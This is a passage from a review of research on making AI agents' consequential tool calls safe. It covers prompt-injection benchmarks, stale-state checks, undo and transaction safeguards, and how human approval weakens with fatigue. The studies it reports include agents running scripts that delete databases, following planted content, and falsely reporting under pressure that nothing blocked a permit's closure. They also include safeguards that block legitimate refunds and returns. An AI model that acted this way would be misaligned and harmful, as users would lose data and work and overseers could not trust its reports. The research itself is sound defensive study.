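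Jiang and colleagues' defence watches the page while the model plans and cancels the action if anything relevant changes. They added it to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The flaw appeared in every case without the defence and in none with it. A warning in the prompt made no difference. The page could still change unnoticed between the last check and the click, but that gap was about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. Advertisements and other page elements often change harmlessly, though, and cancelling an action each time can leave the user with unfinished work.

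Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this cost on a real database. They tested 16 operations, such as putting a data snapshot into service after it had passed validation. A new entry in the audit log changes the snapshot's record without making the operation unsafe, whereas a failed validation makes it unsafe. The researchers introduced both sorts of change just before the agent's write, and compared conditions that the database could check as part of the write itself:

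| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe writes | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| The record has not changed | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

When the program checked first and then wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. The researchers had timed each change to fall between the check and the write, so this is a worst case. In the refund task, even an agent that always checks eligibility therefore needs a payment system that checks again when it pays.

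The last condition in the table depends on someone listing the right facts. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their list didn't cover, all five got through.

### The SABER workspace benchmark

Hu and colleagues' workspace benchmark, *SABER*, is separate from Cuadron and colleagues' paper of the same name on state-changing calls. The benchmark has 716 tasks in which a coding agent works in a sandboxed project with source code, configuration files and a history of earlier changes. Commands in the sandbox really delete files or alter permissions.

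Public reports of security flaws in AI development tools were one source of the tasks, along with earlier benchmarks and everyday situations such as clearing a full disk in a hurry. In one reported flaw, a tool treated text from the project's files as trusted instructions. In another, the text that described a resource could carry an injection. The researchers built tasks from this material in three stages:

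1. One researcher reduced each source to a seed consisting of a user's request, a project layout, an unsafe path and a safe path. This produced 455 seeds.
2. Another turned the seeds into working projects and added 261 variants.
3. A third reviewed all the tasks and revised 501 of them, nearly always to fix technical faults.

The tasks copy the type of failure described in a report but not the original attack, so a model's score doesn't show whether the reported attack would work on that model.

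A rule-based program checks each run for harm by searching for commands and tool calls that are unsafe in that task, and for changes such as mass deletion or leaked passwords. A language model then looks for harm that the rules missed, including harm from several steps that each look harmless. It can add violations but not remove them. The rules alone caught 69.8% of the harmful runs. People reviewed 360 runs that had involved the language model and agreed with its label in 97.2% of them.

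The harm rate leaves out runs in which the agent got nowhere or refused although a safe path existed, so a model can't score well by doing nothing. The table shows harmful runs as a share of the rest:

| Model | All tasks | Malicious content in the project | No attacker, but a risky shortcut | Warnings in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
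| GLM-5 | 71.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |
| All 13 models | 73.8% | 70.1% | 68.3% | 82.5% |

Agents did harm almost as often without an attacker as with one, but the tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The 70.1% harm rate with an attacker also isn't an injection success rate, because the judge attributed only 58.6% of those harmful runs, or about 41% of all runs counted in that group, to the agent following the planted content. Most of the other harmful runs involved a misunderstanding of the task.

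Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did much worse here than on AgentDyn, probably because the agent has to use many of the malicious files to do its job. In one task, the user asks the agent to test a script that updates a database. The script contains disguised commands that delete the tables of users and orders. GPT-5.4 ran the script without first reading it, which would have taken one read-only call, deleting both tables. It then read the script, recognised the danger and stopped. In 9.0% of Opus 4.6's harmful runs, the agent also stopped for safety reasons only after the damage was done.

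In tasks that could leave harmful changes in place after the run ended, such as commands in a file that runs at the start of every session, 75.8% of the runs counted were harmful.

Every task contains a hazard, so these percentages don't describe ordinary coding. They also depend on the harness, especially for the two best models. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5.4's harm rate was 60.7% in the researchers' own simple loop, 45.3% in one public framework and 39.2% in another. But it failed or refused unnecessarily more than twice as often in the public frameworks.

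### How ordinary errors help an attacker

A skipped check or wrong argument may do no harm on most days and still give an attacker an opening. The evidence for these links varies, and most of the measurements come from tests without an attacker:

| Error | How it could help an attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | Removes a barrier to a harmful action | Measured for a software guard: leaving out one condition raised unsafe actions from zero to as much as 8.3% in Zheng and colleagues' simulator. |
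| Wrong argument | Makes a later check compare the wrong value | Measured without an attacker: 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard relied on a version number copied out by the model. |
| Result ignored | Lets pressure override a check the agent has made | Observed in individual runs with an adaptive attacker. |
| Unnecessary call | Brings more untrusted text into the context | Inferred |
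| Extra calls between check and action | Give the facts more time to change | Inferred from the measured gaps between calls |

An otherwise sound version check can fail when the model copies the version number incorrectly. The check allows a write only if the record still has the version the agent saw. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes that number happened to match the changed record, and the unsafe write went through. When the software kept the number instead of relying on the model to repeat it, no unsafe write went through.

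*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an agent ignoring a tool result. The attacker is a language model that poses as an impatient user and adapts its next message to what the agent has done. In one run, the agent had to prepare a building permit for closure. It looked up the records and found that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. After two more messages urging it to hurry, the agent reported that nothing prevented closure and closed the permit.

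Across 12 agents and 1,072 scenarios, judges rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. The pressure came openly from the user, and a run counted as unsafe whether or not the attacker's messages had caused the behaviour, so this figure is not a prompt-injection rate. Explicit warnings about authority and safety reduced the rate for most types of risk.

No test here varied the number of unnecessary calls to see whether injections became more frequent, but simple probability suggests they would. If one look-up in a thousand returns planted text, an agent that makes six look-ups encounters some in 0.6% of runs, and one that makes 60 does so in 5.8%. The real increase could be smaller if the extra calls only reread the company's own records, or larger if they search the open web. Necessary checks carry the same risk, and any look-up can reveal a deception as well as introduce one, so the trade-off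 between skipped and unnecessary calls also affects security.

### Attack success rates and real attacks

An attack success rate shows how often an attack works once an agent has met it. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages do not give the probability of a breach in real use. A rough estimate of that would be:

successful attacks = number of runs × share of runs that meet an attack × success rate

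Suppose a company runs an agent a million times, and one run in 100,000 contains planted text. About three attacks would succeed at Opus 4.8's browser rate without safeguards (31.5%), compared with an expected 0.05 at its rate with safeguards (0.5%). But if someone targeted the company and got planted text into one run in a hundred, about 50 attacks would succeed despite the safeguards. None of these tests measures the share of runs that meet an attack, and that share would probably rise as agents gained access to more money and data.

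Real attackers choose where to attack. An average attack success rate over many environments may overstate the danger from randomly planted text and understate the danger from an attacker who has found the weakest environment. The harm from a successful attack also varies, from a click on the wrong advertisement to a deleted database.

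## Trials of safeguards around consequential actions

A check that stops a wrong call prevents the harm whether an attacker caused the call or the agent made an ordinary mistake. Some checks act before a call runs, some hold back its effects during the task, and others limit the damage afterwards. All of them cause some delay, false alarms or unfinished work. Blocking every call would prevent all harm but get nothing done, so a trial is informative only if it measures both the harm prevented and these drawbacks.

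### Weighing a call before it runs

CASEL, the system in which Zhang and colleagues multiply the chance of error by the size of the consequence, sits between the model and the tools. For each proposed call, it takes these steps:

1. It estimates the chance that the call is wrong, and adjusts the estimate with past records so that calls rated at 20% turn out wrong about 20% of the time.
2. It estimates the severity of an error from the type of tool and the scope of the call, such as the amount of money involved.
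3. It multiplies the two to get a risk score.
4. If the request is ambiguous, it asks the user. If the agent's information is out of date, it looks the facts up again.
5. If the risk exceeds a calibrated threshold, it rules out running the call directly.
6. It chooses the cheapest of the remaining options that suit the action's reversibility: run the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), seek a person's approval or abstain.

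In an invented example, a deletion has a 2% chance of being wrong and a severity of 50, while a look-up has a 30% chance and a severity of 1. Multiplying chance by severity gives 1.0 for the deletion and 0.3 for the look-up, so the deletion deserves more scrutiny even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

In the last step, an option's total penalty is the risk it leaves plus penalties for computing and for people's time. Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. The table applies their standard penalties for computing and time to three invented calls, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. CASEL's severity scale runs from 0 to 1.

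| Call | Severity | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | not available | not available | Run directly |
| File edit | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | not available | Sandbox |
| Bank transfer | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | not available | 0.06 | Approval |

At these prices, even an action of the highest severity would run unchecked if its estimated chance of error were 2%, because verification would cost more than the risk it removes. The threshold in step 5 can prevent this. The operator sets a limit ε on the average loss from calls that run directly, and accepts a threshold only if past records satisfy:

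observed average loss + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε

Here K is the number of thresholds considered, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of past calls below the threshold. With records from 40,000 simulated runs, the square-root term was about 0.01, so no threshold could guarantee an average loss below that. Few operators are likely to have that many labelled runs. The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster among thousands of harmless calls.

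The trial was a simulation with 6,000 test runs of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. A run counted as harmful if at least one failed action had a severity of 0.45 or more. Every method below the first row had the same computing budget and could choose from the same checks.

| Method | Harmful runs | Runs with no failed action | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
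| Check the calls most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Check the calls with the highest risk score | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a risk budget for the whole run | 11.8% | 45.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL halved the share of harmful runs compared with checking the least certain calls. But ranking calls by risk score alone reduced harm slightly more, so the cost calculation mainly saved people's time. Matching the check to how reversible the action was mattered more. When CASEL could only verify, 15.5% of runs were harmful. The budget for the whole run backfired because CASEL used checks on low-risk actions late in the run, after the budget ran out.

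These results depend on how well the checks work, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of harmful runs tripled to 21.0%. They did not test abstaining or refreshing outdated information.

### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests reversibility more directly. Before allowing an action, it looks for calls that would undo it, using a handwritten list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a partial remedy such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an action with no remedy scores 0. A whole undo sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the original action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. It doesn't run the undo sequence, so a high score doesn't prove that recovery would work.

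Kang and colleagues tested six models in the three customer-service settings of τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. Average reward, which measures task success from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. These are four of the models:

| Model | Airline, no check | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no check | Retail, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
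| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

On airline tasks, POLAR helped weak agents and hurt stronger ones. In retail, it often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, even though the customer may want them. Reversibility indicates how bad a mistake would be, but not whether the action is a mistake. A correct refund is as hard to undo as a wrong one, so a rule that blocks irreversible actions will block both.

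It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. With nearly all the undo rules removed, POLAR blocked almost every call that would change something, yet Qwen3-8B's airline reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The gain may simply come from stopping a weak agent from acting. Reward also doesn't measure harm, so the trial can't show how many damaging actions POLAR prevented.

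### Turning silent failures into visible ones

Some mistakes can be detected from the form of a call alone. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) sorts outcomes into successes and two kinds of failure. A clean failure produces an error the agent can respond to, while a silent failure is one where the action takes effect in the wrong way or the wrong place. Althoubi aims to turn silent failures into clean ones with fixed rules that need no language model.

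For shell commands, the check tests whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the command's options. Althoubi tried it on 9,930 commands, of which 1,986 were valid. The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands without rejecting a valid one. Adding the third raised this to 95.8% but also flagged 10.0% of the valid commands, because help texts are incomplete. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false alarms to 7.0% without missing more errors. A check typically took 2.55 milliseconds once the program's options were stored.

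Many of these invalid commands would have produced an error message anyway, so the results for code edits are more relevant to silent failure. An agent can specify an edit by line number or by quoting the code to replace. If someone inserts a line above the target after the agent has read the file, the agent's line number is still valid but refers to the wrong line. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line caused silent damage in 99.1% of cases. Edits that had to match the quoted code exactly were never applied in the wrong place, because a failed match stopped the edit.

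Exact matching also rejects many good edits when the spacing has changed. Althoubi built a tool that accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best one. This tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for looser matching. The looser method made silent errors in 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits that changed several places at once.

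These checks can't judge whether an action is right, so a well-formed request to refund C1 instead of C2 would pass. They also examine the command as the model wrote it, so they would not catch Git Bash removing backslashes later. The tests used artificial errors, and all 42 commands and 9 edits in the small sample of real model output were valid.

### Holding effects back until the task is complete

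Checking tool calls one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise it, and post the summary to a company chat. Each step is normal, but together they can reveal the password.

Databases have long used transactions to group operations. In a bank transfer, the database must subtract the money from one account and add it to another, and a transaction ensures that either both changes take effect or neither does. The point at which they become permanent is the commit, and cancelling them before or after a failure is a rollback. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply the idea to a whole agent task:

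1. The agent changes files in a private copy, which it can read as though the changes were real.
2. Messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which results went into each later file, message or command.
4. At the end, it checks the files, the waiting effects and the agent's permissions together.
5. If they pass, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

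Cordon delays messages before sending them because it can't retrieve them from someone else's inbox the way a database can restore an old account balance in its own records. Once a message is released, the only options left are to keep a record of it and perhaps send a correction.

To test the safeguard Cordon, researchers built 45 risky workflows, combining nine types of existing defence with five types of danger. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. The existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon intercepted it in all 45. Since every workflow contained a danger, a system that stopped everything would have had the same score. Results on ordinary tasks are better evidence that Cordon is selective. The success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, and 100% either way on a subset of Terminal-Bench.

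Risky workflows took an average of 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6 when a reviewer approved the flagged actions, and 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected them, because rejection ended the run sooner. The 45 workflows produced between 36 and 45 approval requests, so the protection depends partly on whether the reviewer reads them carefully. Discarding the file changes took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 recovery tests.

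Holding back effects is harder when a later step needs the result of an earlier one. In the refund task, the notice needs the refund number, so the refund and the notice can't both wait for one final check. The facts are also more likely to change during a delay, and the payment system would still have to check eligibility when it pays. Chen and colleagues add that Cordon can't contain tools whose effects it can't observe, such as unsupported plug-ins.

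### Retrying after a timeout

An agent can make a correct call and still not know whether it worked. For example, an agent requests a refund and the payment system issues it, but the reply is lost and the agent sees only a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had failed, so trying again may refund the customer twice, while giving up may leave the customer with no refund.

A request identifier removes the danger. The agent or its harness attaches an identifier to the refund and uses the same one for every retry. The payment system keeps a record of identifiers it has processed, and answers a repeated one with the original result instead of paying again:

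```
First try   refund(charge="C2", request_id="req-81")   timeout
Retry       refund(charge="C2", request_id="req-81")   R42, already issued
```

An identifier can make a refund request idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. Using a new identifier for each retry would remove this protection against duplicate refunds, and reusing an old one for a different refund could block a payment the customer is owed.

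In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested how much such features matter by changing only the interface between agent and tool, keeping the tasks, the faults and the systems behind the tools the same. Three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) used both versions of the interface.

| Added to the interface | Outcome | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifiers and related rules | Duplicate effects after a lost reply | 56.9 points fewer |
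| Conditions on writes | Actions based on outdated facts or permissions | 50.0 points fewer |
| A way to check the final state | False reports of the result | 27.8 points fewer |
| A way to resume an interrupted call | Recovery from the interruption | 100 points more |

The test design almost guaranteed the last result, because an agent with no way to resume had little chance of recovering. The other results depend more on the model. Checking the final state reduced false reports by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but did not reduce them for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success. In a separate test with a stored database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe writes, while the better ones produced none.

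Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so the figures measure what the features do after a fault, not how often faults occur. The main drawback is probably the development work, which includes deciding which requests count as the same, how long to keep a record of them, and what would prove that a refund has gone through.

### Approval given by habit

Human approval is the usual last resort for calls that software can't judge. It worked well with the simulated user in Cuadron and colleagues' trial, but real users see many more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

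A test with known dangerous commands is stronger evidence of this than Claude Code's high approval rate. According to the developer blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

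If these testers are typical, CASEL relies far too heavily on approval. Its simulation assumes that a reviewer removes 96% of errors. If approval removed only 13.6%, the cost of using it for the bank transfer in the earlier table would be 0.21 instead of 0.06. That is worse than running the transfer unchecked, so CASEL should choose verification. The comparison is rough because a dangerous command isn't the same as a wrong transfer, and a finance clerk may read more carefully than a programmer. But an operator should measure how many bad actions reviewers catch before relying on them.

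*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose one filter forwards every action to the reviewer, who is tired by late in the session and catches only 5% of the dangerous ones. Another filter forwards only a few actions, including 80% of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer is still fresh enough to catch 17% of those. With the second filter, the reviewer stops about 14% of all dangerous actions, nearly three times as many. Attackers could also tire reviewers deliberately or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

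Users may also lack the information they need to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not given enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as with the password in the chat summary. A useful approval request would describe the command's effects, such as "delete 4,000 files, with no backup", as well as the command.

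*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated review systems missed some attempts to exceed the agent's permissions when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Even an 89% catch rate would let through about one dangerous command in nine. The comparison comes from the company that sells the classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable.

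### Asking for help in time

A person can help more by supplying a missing fact than by approving an action that depends on it, but only if the agent asks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask, using 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps that the agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing. One database question, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about a real gap.

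The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do the work but didn't get the information they needed. GPT-5.4 rarely noticed that information was missing, so it continued with wrong assumptions. Claude more often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, which resembles the knowing-doing gap in the calculator experiments.

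To discourage agents from asking about everything, the benchmark also scores the questions. Precision is the share of questions that addressed a real gap, recall is the share of gaps resolved, and the combined score is:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but wastes 92% of its questions scores only 14.5%. Claude scored 57.5% on the database tasks and 29.9% on the programming tasks.

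Training can improve how well models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for each relevant question and penalised it slightly for each irrelevant one. The model asked better questions and succeeded more often, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa. Newer models ask much better questions than those in the table. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3. Both scores are higher than any success rate or Ask-F1 score in the original paper when models had to ask.

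The timing of a question matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary detail from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. They reasoned that a late answer can help only with work that doesn't already depend on a wrong guess. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on the missing detail, then:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

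These are the success rates when the missing detail was the goal of the task, again counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded:

| Set of tasks | Never told | Told at 10% of the run | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (short tool tasks) | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
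| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 12% | 11% | 10% | 12% | 20% |

Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that learning the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the run, and that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The first claim fits only MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer near the end raised success from 46% to 71%, probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. The office tasks were so difficult that timing made little difference to the results. Each row also covered only 18 to 65 combinations of task and model.

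When the models were free to choose when to ask questions about the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through. That may be early enough if the agent is drafting something it can revise, but it is too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

But agents can't ask about everything at the start. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had only the task description. A sensible rule would be to confirm the goal first, use read-only calls to find out what else is unclear, and ask about that before the first irreversible action. Nobody has tested that rule here, and a real colleague may take longer to reply than the simulated one in HiL-Bench, which answered at once.

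### Whether better models will make safeguards unnecessary

Several of these results suggest that stronger models may need fewer safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from checking the final state, POLAR made the stronger agents worse, and newer models are much better at asking for missing information. A safeguard designed for a weak agent can hurt a strong one more by blocking its work than it helps by preventing errors. If models keep improving, operators can expect to remove some checks.

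Wang replies that even a skilled agent can't work out information that the interface doesn't provide. After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so it doesn't know whether to stop or retry. Suppose the refund went through in 30% of timeouts. An agent that always retries will pay twice in 30% of timeouts, and one that never retries will leave the customer unpaid in 70%. With no information beyond the timeout, an agent can't get its error rate below 30%, however well it reasons. With a request identifier, it can retry safely whether or not the first refund went through.

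This reply is correct, but it applies only when the agent can't find out whether the refund went through. If the agent can look up the customer's recent refunds, a capable model can check before it retries, though a weaker one might not. The reply still holds if the refund is being processed and doesn't yet appear. It doesn't support safeguards such as POLAR's veto, which is meant to prevent bad decisions rather than reveal missing facts.

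Where it does apply, the fix is outside the model. In the timeout example, the payment system needs to recognise a repeated request. Banks and shops can add this check without waiting for a better model, and it could also prevent a duplicate refund when a person clicks the refund button twice.
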